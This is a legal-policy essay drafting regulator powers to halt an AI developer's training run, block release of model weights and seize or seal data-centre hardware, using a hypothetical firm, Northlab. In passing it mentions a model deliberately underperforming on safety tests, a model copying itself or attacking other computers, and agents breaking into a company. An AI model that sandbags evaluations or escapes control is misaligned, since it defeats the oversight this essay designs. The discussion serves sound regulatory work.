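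Compensation would make mistaken orders to stop less harmful, but American companies cannot count on the Constitution to provide it. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. A statute could promise to reimburse a company for the cost of idle chips if the regulator's evidence turns out to be wrong and the company did not mislead the regulator. The treasury should pay, because officials might become a little too cautious if the money came from their own budget.

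### An order for Northlab

The regulator first needs a statutory power. A short one could combine the time limit of the Clean Air Act with the British notice's focus on repair:

> (1) If a credible risk exists and no milder order would avert it, the Authority may order a developer to pause any process that changes a model's weights, or any use of the model. (2) The order must state the facts behind it and what the developer must do to have it lifted. (3) The order lapses after 14 days unless a court extends it.

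On the morning of day 46, the regulator could then send Northlab this order:

> (1) From 10:00 today, Northlab must pause every process that changes the weights of the model or any copy, wherever the copy is, and must not let anyone else continue it. (2) Northlab may use the hour before then to save everything it needs to resume the run. (3) Northlab may run the model only for tests agreed with the Authority, on machines without an outside connection. It may change the weights of a separate copy on the same terms, to remove the capability described in point 5. (4) Northlab must keep all checkpoints, code, training data and logs, and give the Authority the fingerprint of each checkpoint by 18:00 today. (5) The Authority is making this order because a saved checkpoint gave workable help with a weapon in tests that ended on day 45. The confidential annex describes the tests. (6) The order ends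 when the model that Northlab intends to continue training has passed the tests in the annex twice, and in any case at 10:00 on day 60 unless a court extends it. (7) The order does not affect Northlab's other projects or anyone else's machines in the hall.

The hour's warning in paragraph 2 saves money at little risk. If Northlab normally saves its work every four hours, cutting the power without warning could waste up to 16,000 chip-hours, or $40,000. The regulator should drop paragraph 2 if a model is attacking other computers or copying itself, because every minute of warning gives the model more time to continue.

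Northlab can end the halt only by removing the dangerous capability, which probably requires changing the weights. Paragraph 1 forbids that, so without the second sentence of paragraph 3, the company would probably have no way to end the halt. The FAA's permits for empty flights and the American exemption for workers who remove a danger solve the same problem. A filter on the model's answers, like the one that allowed Fable 5 to return, would not be enough here, because anyone who downloads Northlab's weights could run the model without it.

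Northlab may object, correctly, that passing a test twice proves little because a model can underperform on purpose. This is a reason to improve the tests. If the order required proof that the model was safe, no developer could comply, and the pause would become a ban that no legislature had voted for. If the results are still unclear by day 60, the regulator would have to persuade a judge that the remaining doubt justifies more time.

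Paragraph 1 covers the copy abroad because it binds the company, wherever its machines are. Officials cannot enter a foreign data centre, but they can penalise Northlab at home if it resumes the run in one. This works only while Northlab has staff or assets in its home country, and only if someone notices that the run has resumed.

The order does not stop Northlab from publishing what it already has. The testers found the dangerous capability in a saved checkpoint, which an angry or nearly bankrupt company could release on day 47 without any further training. Paragraph 3 forbids running the model, but the company could put the file online without running it. The regulator would need a separate order against release, and should serve both at the same time.

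## Restricting publication and release

Suppose that on day 60 Northlab plans to release its model's weights, publish a paper on its training method and the code that implements it, and open a website where people can try the model. An order against "the release" would not make clear which of these it covered. They carry different dangers, and the law protects them to different degrees.

| What Northlab would release | What other people could do with it | Protection under free-speech law | Can Northlab take it back? |
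|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the method and check it | Strongest | No |
| Training code | Use the method, if they have enough chips | Strong where people read it to learn, weaker where it only runs a machine | No |
| Weights | Run and alter the model on their own machines | Unsettled, probably weak | No |
| Access to a hosted model | Ask it questions for as long as Northlab lets them | Unsettled | Yes, except for answers that users have saved |

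Free-speech law mostly protects communication between people, and a research paper has no other function. Code also runs machines, but engineers read it to learn how a method works. People learn little from reading a model's billions of weights, so a court is more likely to treat them as a tool.

A company can withdraw a model it hosts, because the weights stay on its machines, but it can't recall weights it has released. Anthropic could therefore withdraw two hosted models within hours in June 2026 and restore them later. Weights can leak even when the developer limits who gets them. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on an internet forum. A regulator can sometimes wait until after a hosted model launches to decide whether to restrict it, but it has to decide about weights before their release.

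### What the EU can order

The EU's main power over releases comes from Article 93 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

Several steps normally come first. The European Commission calls technical dialogues with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice". If those fail, the Office can demand documents and test the model under Articles 91 and 92. It may then open a structured dialogue about the measure it is considering. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Springlex (2024), an unofficial collection of EU law, reproduces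 a recital that adds the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules, which normally give a company at least ten working days to respond.

A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a measure can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The maximum is the same for withholding a document, and it seems too low for a company that has defied a recall. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear it before imposing a fine, and the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

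Article 93 is also too vague about when the Commission can request a recall. The Commission can ask for measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall is much harsher and should have a more precise standard, but the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The Court of Justice would probably use proportionality to demand strong evidence anyway, but a company cannot tell from the text what evidence would be enough for a recall.

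The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the final version of the draft that Uuk criticised, gives the Commission a faster procedure for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, the Commission may order interim measures on a prima facie finding of an infringement (one that looks right at first sight). These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

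A provider could object that the Commission had no authority to create this power. The AI Act lets the Commission adopt detailed rules on evaluations and on the procedure for fines, and neither power obviously covers blocking a product. In the Digital Services Act, the legislature itself granted the power to order interim measures. The Commission's best reply is *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), where the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases because its final decisions might otherwise come too late, even though the governing regulation never mentioned such measures. That reasoning applies very well to the publication of model weights, but an explicit power in the Act would have been safer.

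The European Commission may also lack the power to stop a model's first release. The definition of a general-purpose model on its *Article 3* page excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market, and that exclusion might last until the moment of release. The Commission could answer that a finished model awaiting publication is no longer in development, and that providers must notify it of the most advanced models while still building them. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has ruled on either.

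### Recalling a file that anyone can copy

The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" for AI systems, the products that companies build on models, but not for the models themselves. If a court applied the definition of recall to models, it would cover any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of a model to its provider, or taking it out of service or disabling it, once deployers have it. Returning a file achieves nothing if the sender keeps a copy, and a developer cannot disable weights on somebody else's computer. Because the definition requires only an aim, the company would not have to succeed. The definition would not cover a hobbyist with the weights at home, because the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers.

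The provider can still take the file down, ask other platforms to do the same, and warn its business customers. The regulator can act against companies that keep selling services built on the model. These steps would reduce casual misuse but would not stop a determined group that already had a copy. Licence terms rarely help, because common open licences such as Apache 2.0 cannot be revoked for users who comply with them.

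Model weights can also spread faster than a regulator can recall them. A one-terabyte model takes about two and a quarter hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a company has ten working days to respond to a proposed recall, thousands of copies could spread before its answer is due. Restricting a model before release is therefore the only measure in Article 93 that does much to stop its weights from spreading.

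A statute should still say what it expects of a company after release. One definition might be:

> For published weights, "recall" means that the developer stops distributing them, asks every known hosting platform to remove them, warns every known recipient, and tells the Authority which copies it could not reach.

A developer could comply with this, and a court could check whether it had. Regulators would need a separate power to force other people to delete their copies.

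### The Senate draft

In September 2026 US senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the bill would cover only the most advanced models, impose a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, and override state AI laws. A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The negotiators were two Republicans, Senate majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, who wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

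The senators had published no text and had not agreed on how much power the government would get. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said a committee could take up a bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. In December Newsweek reported that a bipartisan draft on overriding state laws had not yet been introduced, though this may be a different draft.

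Much would depend on how the eventual text defines "release" and on whether the government or the company has to go to court. If "release" means only selling access, Northlab could still publish its weights for free. If the government can block a model by itself, the company has to sue while its product stays off the market. A statute could instead require the government to go to court and prove its case, which would also be much easier to defend under the First Amendment.

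### Bans before publication in American law

A prior restraint is an official ban on speech before it happens, rather than a punishment afterwards. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War and lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court.

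Mark and Scher read the case as allowing the government to block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. That wording comes from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, which only Justice White joined. In its own brief opinion, the Court said that the government bears a heavy burden and had not met it. A drafter should plan for Stewart's test, but it is less settled than Mark and Scher suggest. White's separate opinion is more useful for drafting because he found the government's case too weak "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization".

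In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government had such an authorisation. A magazine planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, pieced together from public sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act expressly restricts this kind of information and lets the government seek an injunction, and the judge in Wisconsin relied on that to distinguish the case from the Pentagon Papers case. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but banned publication because it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster.

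The ban lasted about six months, until another newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court reviewed the decision. *Progressive* is weak authority because it binds no other court. The case also shows a practical limit on any secrecy order, since other people may have the same information.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are secret from the moment they exist, unless officials declassify them. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule covers private and university research as well as government research. Disclosing the data is a crime if the person intends to harm the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to harm it. The penalty is lighter in the second case.

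Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency concludes that disclosing an invention in a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep it secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering his encryption device. He protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within weeks. The Act would do little to restrict Northlab, because a company that intends to give its weights away has no need to apply for a patent on them.

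The leading case on whether code is speech also concerned encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1996 a federal court agreed with him that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeal panel also ruled for him in 1999, partly because the licensing rules set no firm deadlines and gave applicants no proper route to a court. The appeal court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

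### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher use these cases to test a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing a model, and a secrecy system for AI research like the one in the Atomic Energy Act. They expect courts to uphold licensing and think secrecy would be much harder to defend.

They begin their case for licensing by claiming that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads, and say that the appeal court in *Bernstein* refused to protect it, but the panel left that question open. The comparison is still sensible, but researchers study published weights to find out how models work, and they would argue that a ban keeps scientific material from them, much as a ban on Snuffle would have done.

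If weights are speech, the outcome depends on why the government restricts them. A rule that applies regardless of what the speech says, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, must serve an important aim without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule aimed at particular content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling aim, and few such rules survive a court challenge. Courts have often treated restrictions on software as the first kind because of what the software does. One federal court, for instance, let a prosecution proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, although he argued that code is speech. Mark and Scher concede that a test for bioweapon instructions might be the second kind.

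For that case they rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful activities. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. But the Court stressed that the ban covered only support coordinated with those groups, not independent speech. Northlab would be publishing to the general public without coordinating with anyone. *Holder* helps to show that preventing mass death is a compelling aim, which few judges would doubt, but it does little to settle whether a ban on publishing weights is narrow enough.

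Licensing also needs procedural safeguards. Mark and Scher list clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. Even a content-neutral system needs adequate standards and effective judicial review under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the parks case Mark and Scher cite for their claim that such a system can do without these safeguards. Nobody knows whether a court would treat the licensing system as content-neutral, so a drafter should include all four. A regulator with real evidence would have little trouble meeting them.

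Secrecy for research is harder to justify. The president's ordinary classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so Congress would have to extend it to private laboratories. Using it to stop someone from publishing would be a classic prior restraint. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company, which makes the danger less speculative. But the government would still have to connect that danger to a particular paper, and a paper that makes training 20 per cent cheaper could lead to harm only through several further steps. Showing that the paper would help others move faster might be enough under *Progressive*, but almost certainly not under Stewart's test.

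Secrecy can work when few people hold the knowledge. Mark and Scher recall that physicists, led by Leo Szilard, began withholding nuclear results before any law required it. One unpublished report indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Leading AI companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, so a secrecy law would mainly restrict universities and firms that publish. Such a law would also be hard to enforce. In 2023 Jack Teixeira leaked top-secret military documents in online chat rooms despite a system designed to prevent it, and people who receive a leaked AI method may be able to try it on their own computers.

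### An export licence for a virus

The Dutch government has already used export law to control the publication of a scientific paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of people with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*, and a US advisory board at first recommended publishing it without the methods. The board later changed its mind, but the Dutch government insisted that sending the paper abroad required an export licence under the EU's rules on goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Fouchier applied under protest in April 2012. The government granted the licence within days, and *Science* published the paper in June.

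Erasmus MC went to court because it feared the precedent. The EU rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In 2013 a Dutch district court read both exemptions narrowly, reasoning that the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons. It held that Fouchier's work had a practical aim and that he had combined known techniques in a new way. In 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence. The court said that Erasmus MC already had the licence and so had nothing left to gain from the case.

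The current EU regulation, from 2021, keeps both exemptions, so researchers still do not know how far they extend. The same uncertainty could easily arise with AI, because a laboratory that wants to publish will usually accept a licence instead of risking prosecution, and a court may then have no dispute to resolve.

Export law could also apply to weights if they count as software or technology, because making either available online to people outside the EU can be an export. A member state may also require a licence, on grounds of public security, for items that are not on the EU's control list. This would give it power over Northlab if Northlab is in the EU. But, like American export control, it would let Northlab give the weights to someone in the same country, and it would normally stop applying once the weights were public.

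A statute written for the purpose would also have to respect freedom of expression. The German Basic Law forbids censorship, which rules out a general duty to submit papers for approval but probably not an order against one dangerous passage. The European Convention on Human Rights permits prior restraints but requires courts to examine them with particular care. In the *Spycatcher* case, *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an order that stopped newspapers from printing a former spy's allegations, but only until his book appeared in the United States. After that the allegations were no longer secret, and continuing the ban violated the Convention. An order against Northlab would have the same problem if a rival published an equally capable model.

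### An order against Northlab's release

The regulator needs a power that treats the four items differently:

> (1) If a credible risk exists and no milder order would avert it, the Authority may forbid a developer to publish or transfer a model's weights, or to give outsiders access to the model. (2) The Authority may forbid the publication of a passage of code or text only if that passage would itself give substantial help in killing or seriously injuring many people. (3) The Authority must apply to a court within three days and prove to the court that these conditions are met. The order lapses after 14 days unless the court confirms it.

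Paragraph 2 might satisfy a European court, but an American drafter would have to replace "substantial help" with something closer to Stewart's test, at least for a paper. Paragraph 3 puts the burden on the government, as American licensing cases require, and gives European judges the safeguard missing in *Gillan*.

On day 46, together with the halt order, Northlab receives this:

> (1) From 10:00 today, Northlab must not publish or transfer the weights of the model or of any checkpoint, wherever the copy is. (2) It must cancel any scheduled upload, end any outside access, and confirm both by 18:00. (3) It may publish its paper and training code, except for the test questions and answers listed in the confidential annex. (4) The order ends when the version Northlab intends to publish has passed the tests in the annex twice, without filters and after the testers have tried to restore the dangerous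 capability by further training. It also ends if the court refuses to confirm it.

The test in paragraph 4 is stricter than the one in the halt order because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further. If the model gives the weapon advice again after a few hours of tuning, Northlab has only hidden the capability.

The regulator should apply to the court early. Unless the court confirms the order, it would lapse at 10:00 on day 60, just as Northlab is due to publish. The three-day limit ensures that the case reaches a judge by day 49, which leaves 11 days for a decision.

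Northlab may ask for a milder restriction that lets it offer the model on its website, with a filter on the answers, while keeping the weights private, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the filter held up in testing, the regulator ought to agree and amend both orders, because Northlab could then earn some money from the model and still switch it off if users found a way round the filter. The ban on publishing the weights would stay.

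These restrictions do not physically prevent a release. The weights fit on a portable drive, and an employee who thinks the model belongs to everyone could walk out with a copy. Penalties will deter most people, but if the regulator has evidence that somebody at Northlab intends to publish anyway, it will need to take control of the machines that hold the weights.

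## Seizing computers and sealing premises

Officials who need control of Northlab's machines can seize them as evidence, seize them to avert a danger, seal them in place, or ask a court to confiscate them. A legal power to do one of these things rarely includes the others.

Outside AI, legislatures have treated seizure, confiscation and sealing as separate powers. Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* has one section for seizing evidence, another for seizing suspected weapons and a third for confiscation, which it calls forfeiture. The EU's main procedural law for competition cases, Regulation 1/2003 (EUR-Lex, 2009), includes a power to seal premises.

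| Measure | Purpose | Duration | Model for the legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure as evidence | Proving an offence | Until officials have a reliable copy, or the case ends | Chemical Weapons Act, section 29: a warrant, on suspicion of an offence |
| Seizure to avert danger | Keeping an object from causing harm | As long as the danger lasts | Chemical Weapons Act, section 5; Health and Safety at Work Act, section 25 |
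| Sealing | Making any use of a room, machine or record detectable | Usually hours or days | Regulation 1/2003, Article 20: as long as the inspection requires |
| Confiscation | Depriving the owner of the object | Permanent | Chemical Weapons Act, section 30: a court order after a conviction |

The purpose of a seizure determines when officials have to return the object. If they took a disk to prove an offence, an exact copy is usually enough, so they have little reason to keep the original. If they took it because a file on it is dangerous, returning it restores the danger, even if they keep a copy. A regulator that seized Northlab's disks as evidence might therefore have to return them before day 60 with the weights still on them. It might not even be able to seize them, because powers to seize evidence normally require a suspected offence, and building a dangerous model may not be one.

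Confiscation usually comes last. Under section 30, a court that convicts someone may order the forfeiture of anything shown to relate to the offence, but it must first hear anyone else who claims an interest in the object. That hearing would be very important to the company that owns Northlab's chips. American law can be harsher on such owners. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let the state keep a car in which a man had engaged in illegal sexual activity with a prostitute, although his wife co-owned the car and had not known about the offence. An AI statute should state that an owner who did not know about the danger keeps the hardware.

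### Why a power to inspect or halt is not enough

Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 gives inspectors separate powers to enter business premises, examine records, copy them, seal premises or records, and ask staff for explanations. Article 21 grants only the first three for directors' homes and other outside premises. Because the regulation lets officials inspect these places but not seal them, it would be hard to argue that a power to inspect includes a power to seal. Scottish regulations on animals and carcases also list searching premises, seizing equipment and checking the data on a computer as separate powers.

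The EU also included the sealing power in the Digital Markets Act, its law on the largest online platforms, as Prighter's *Investigate, Enforcement and Monitoring powers* shows. It left that power out of Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. A court would probably treat the omission as deliberate, so the AI Office could not seal a server under those articles, however dangerous the model on it was.

A halt order requires the developer to stop but leaves it in control of the machines and passwords. If Northlab disobeys, the regulator can seek a penalty or a court order, but whether it can also take the machines depends on the statute. Under the model building code that the German states follow, the authority may order building work to stop and, if the builders carry on, may seal the site or take their machines and materials into official custody. An AI statute could likewise allow seizure when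 a developer disobeys a halt order. Disobedience is much easier to prove than the underlying danger, since inspectors may only have to show that the chips are still running.

### What a seal proves

A seal works because it shows that somebody has opened the door and the law punishes that, though the seal itself is too weak to keep anyone out. Under Article 23 of Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission may fine a company up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover for a broken seal, even if the company was only negligent.

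The Commission first used this power against the energy company E.ON Energie. On 29 May 2006, ten officials from the Commission and the German competition authority inspected its offices in Munich. They put the documents they wanted to study into a room, locked it, stuck a plastic seal across the door and its frame, and took the key. Both authorities and the company signed a record of the sealing. Twenty other keys opened the door, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012). The next morning the seal was still on the door, but it had moved about two millimetres, and the word "VOID" had appeared all over it, as it does when someone peels the seal off.

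The Commission fined E.ON €38 million. E.ON replied that the label had passed its shelf life, and that a cleaning product, damp air or vibrations from the next room could have produced the marks. It submitted three expert opinions and sworn statements from 20 keyholders, who said they had been elsewhere or had not opened the door.

The Commission must ordinarily prove a breach, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. But the EU courts treated the signed record and the inspectors' observations as direct evidence of a breach, so E.ON had to prove that one of its alternative explanations was true and that it undermined this evidence. It failed, partly because other seals from the same batch had shown no such marks. The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had entered the room, and E.ON was responsible for telling its cleaners what the seal meant. The court's press release, *E.ON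 Energie AG v Commission* (2012), explains that if a company could escape liability merely by suggesting that a seal was defective, the Commission could not use seals.

The judges also accepted the size of the fine, which was 0.14 per cent of E.ON's turnover, about a seventh of the maximum for breaking a seal. The Commission could have fined E.ON up to 10 per cent of turnover for a proven cartel, so a small penalty for breaking seals would have tempted companies to destroy the evidence and pay the smaller fine.

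The result seems fair, but the Commission made its case harder than it needed to be. It used an outdated label, left other keys in circulation, and photographed the seal only in the afternoon, after opening the door. The dispute lasted six and a half years. Inspectors of AI research can avoid most of that trouble by using a fresh seal, collecting every key and taking a photograph before anyone touches the door.

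Companies can reduce the fine by admitting the breach. In April 2010 inspectors found a broken seal at the headquarters of Lyonnaise des Eaux, a French water company. The company admitted that an employee had broken it, though unintentionally. The Commission fined the company and its parent, Suez Environnement, €8 million. Agence Europe's *Suez Environment and LDE are fined for breach of a seal* (2011) reports that the Commission took into account their immediate cooperation, including information that they did not have to give.

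Fines based on turnover, such as 1 per cent, would not deter Northlab, because it has no turnover. An AI statute needs a fixed sum as an alternative, like the €15 million in the AI Act, and probably a criminal offence for the person who breaks the seal.

Inspectors can often secure a computer without sealing anything. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), they may require a company to block user accounts, disconnect running computers from the network and remove drives. They may keep storage devices only until the inspection at the company's premises ends. If they haven't finished searching by then, they can take a copy of the data to Brussels in a sealed envelope and invite the company to watch them open it. They make one written record when they attach a seal and another when they remove it.

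The note bases the power to demand these technical steps on the company's general duty to cooperate. An AI statute should list the steps explicitly, because a developer told to lock out its own engineers would probably object that a duty to help inspectors does not go that far. The Commission has recognised a similar gap in its own powers. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) reported that the Commission was considering new powers to preserve digital evidence and inspect cloud data remotely. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to propose its reform in the third quarter of 2026 and that member states would agree to it in 2027 at the earliest.

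### Seizing a cause of imminent danger

British workplace inspectors can seize items to prevent injury, whereas competition inspectors seal papers to preserve evidence. Section 25 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, *Power to deal with cause of imminent danger* (2014), lets an inspector seize an article or substance and make it harmless, if necessary by destroying it, without asking a judge. The inspector must have reasonable cause to believe that it is a cause of imminent danger of serious personal injury. If it is a substance, or one of a batch of similar articles, the inspector must first take a sample where practicable and give part of it to a responsible person at the premises.

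Officials can often make equipment harmless without destroying it. Rushmoor Borough Council's *Enforcing health and safety* mentions removing fuses and taking the keys to plant rooms, and both would work in a data hall. But the council's page gives the condition for using the power as imminent danger "or" serious personal injury, while the statute has "of" in place of "or". An officer who relied on the council's wording might seize something that could injure people only years later, and would probably lose in court.

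Section 25 would be a poor fit for Northlab. A disk is an article, but the weights on it injure nobody until someone downloads them and builds a weapon, which could take months. An AI statute would need to define imminence by the moment when officials lose control:

> A danger is imminent if a model would probably pass beyond the developer's control before a court could hear the case.

A drafter should also copy the British section's phrase requiring the inspector to judge the object "in the circumstances in which he finds it". A disk is much more dangerous in a server that is about to upload its contents than in a locked cupboard. If disconnecting the server removes the danger, the inspector no longer has grounds to seize it.

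Officials can also hold an item briefly to find out what it is. Section 25A of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets customs officers hold an imported article for up to two working days to help workplace inspectors do their job. The officer doesn't have to believe the article is dangerous, which is acceptable because the hold is so short. An AI regulator could use a similar power to hold a drive at the border while checking its contents.

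### From suspicion to destruction in the Chemical Weapons Act

The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 covers a longer sequence, from the first suspicion to the destruction of a weapon. Officials need more evidence as the steps become more serious.

| Step | What officials need | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the holder (section 4) | Grounds to suspect that an object is a chemical weapon | Forbid the holder to part with it before a set date, and invite arguments that it is not a weapon |
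| Enter and secure (section 5) | Reasonable cause to believe it, and public access, the occupier's consent or a warrant | Make the object safe, then remove it or, if that is not practicable, attach a warning not to touch it |
| Hear objections (sections 6 and 7) | An object in custody or under a warning | Notify the holder and others with an interest during the first six months |
| Decide (sections 6 and 7) | Proper consideration of any objections | Order destruction during the second six months |
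| Return (section 6) | No order to destroy a removed object after twelve months | Give it back |

The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* distinguishes making an object safe from destroying it. An official makes it safe by removing the immediate danger, for instance by neutralising a fuse or smothering the object in foam. Officials can do this at once, but they must wait for objections before destroying the object. The return rule is just as useful, because it requires the government to give the object back if it cannot decide what to do with it. This prevents a temporary seizure from becoming confiscation simply because nobody made a decision.

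The rules for equipment and buildings are different. If the Secretary of State suspects that equipment is part of a chemical weapons production facility, they may forbid its holder to use it, alter it or hand it over. If they have reasonable cause to believe that equipment or a building is part of such a facility, they may order the holder or occupier to destroy or alter it by a set date. If the holder or occupier fails to comply, a justice may issue a warrant for officials to do the work, and the government may recover the cost. The act guarantees no six-month period for objections before an order to demolish a building, which is odd because a building is usually worth more than a canister.

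The act's compensation rules are narrow. A court may compensate people who suffered a loss from the destruction and were not notified, unless officials would have destroyed the property anyway. An owner who was notified and rightly objected has no claim under these sections. This is defensible for nerve gas, which few people have a lawful reason to keep, but it would be unfair to owners of AI chips, which are valuable and have many harmless uses.

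The waiting periods would also be very expensive for the owner if they applied to hardware. At the assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, Northlab's 4,000 chips earn $240,000 a day. Holding them for the first six months would therefore cost Northlab about $44 million, three times the price of the whole training run. Disks cost almost nothing to keep, so the regulator should take the weights and leave the chips wherever the two can be separated.

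### When officials take other people's work

On 1 March 1990, US Secret Service agents with a warrant searched the offices of Steve Jackson Games, a small Texas publisher of role-playing games. They suspected one of its employees, but not the company itself, of helping to spread a document copied from a telephone company's computers. The agents took computers, disks and the drafts of a forthcoming book. One of the computers ran an electronic bulletin board with 365 users and held 162 private messages that the recipients had not yet read.

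The agents kept most of the equipment for more than three months. The book came out late and the company laid off staff. In *Steve Jackson Games v. United States Secret Service* (1993), Judge Sam Sparks found that the agents could have copied everything and returned it within hours, or eight days at the most. He also found that they had read and deleted private messages, despite their denials. He awarded the company about $51,000 under the Privacy Protection Act, which protects people who are preparing something for publication. Each plaintiff, including several users of the bulletin board, received $1,000 under a separate law on stored messages. In 1994 an appeals court rejected a further claim under the wiretap law, because the agents had taken stored messages rather than intercepting them in transit.

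The government lost despite having a warrant, because other statutes protected what was on the machines. Sparks criticised the agents for failing to investigate the company before the search. They could have learned by asking a few questions that it was a publisher and that it stored other people's email. A data hall holds the work of far more people, and its users may include a hospital that cannot wait eight days for its records.

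An American regulator should expect Northlab to cite the Privacy Protection Act, since it is about to publish a paper. The act mainly concerns criminal investigations, and it allows officials to seize a writer's material when immediate seizure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury, so a court would probably uphold a seizure of dangerous weights. Seizing the draft paper too would be much harder to defend, but the regulator can easily avoid the problem by letting the scientists copy their drafts first.

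### Seizure in a shared data hall

Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can deny people access to chips because chips are physical objects. Seizing chips can therefore stop a computation, but it cannot guarantee that nobody else has a copy of the result.

Barnett adds that even a complete, tamper-proof log of a training run would not prove that the weights had never been copied, because a developer with physical access to the hardware might extract them through a side channel, such as the chips' power consumption. The regulator should therefore seize the machines without advance notice, and should not promise a judge that the seizure will contain the model.

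Physically removing computers is also slow. If eight chips share a server and four servers share a rack, Northlab's 4,000 chips fill 500 servers in 125 racks. At about 130 kilograms each, the servers weigh 65 tonnes. Officials would need lorries, a warehouse and several days. They could also damage equipment belonging to an innocent company.

The racks may share power lines and cooling pipes with the hospital's machines. Draining a cooling loop to disconnect one rack could make nearby racks overheat and shut down. Storage can be even harder to separate, because a large storage system often spreads each customer's files across the same set of disks. Removing a disk that holds part of a Northlab checkpoint might then also remove part of a patient's record.

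Cutting the power to a running server can destroy evidence. The server's memory shows which programs are active, who is logged in and where the machine is sending data. All of this is lost when the power goes off, along with any logs not yet written to disk. If the disk is encrypted, the key may exist only in that memory, and officials cannot read the disk without it. They should copy the memory and the logs first, then disconnect the network, and only then shut the machine down. If the model is attacking other computers, they should disconnect the network first, even if evidence is lost.

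The regulator can often get the same protection without removing any servers.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking accounts and access keys | Remote use of the model through those accounts | People with physical access; administrators who can restore an account |
| Taking custody of encryption keys | Anyone reading the encrypted weights | Earlier copies without encryption or with other keys |
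| Sealing and disconnecting single racks | Undetected use of those racks on site, and any use over the network | Everything on other racks |
| Removing disks | Use of the files on those disks | Copies in other servers or abroad |

Custody of keys is the most attractive of these in a shared hall. Northlab's engineers encrypt the checkpoints with a new key under supervision, a court keeps the key, and nobody has to move a disk. The hospital is unaffected, and Northlab can have its model back within minutes if it wins in court. But this fails if an engineer has kept a second copy of the key. The court also needs a backup of the key in a different building, because losing the key would in effect destroy the model.

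### Taking control of Northlab's machines

The draft power to seal premises would let the regulator close Northlab's racks, but nothing drafted so far would let it take away a disk or a password. It needs another power:

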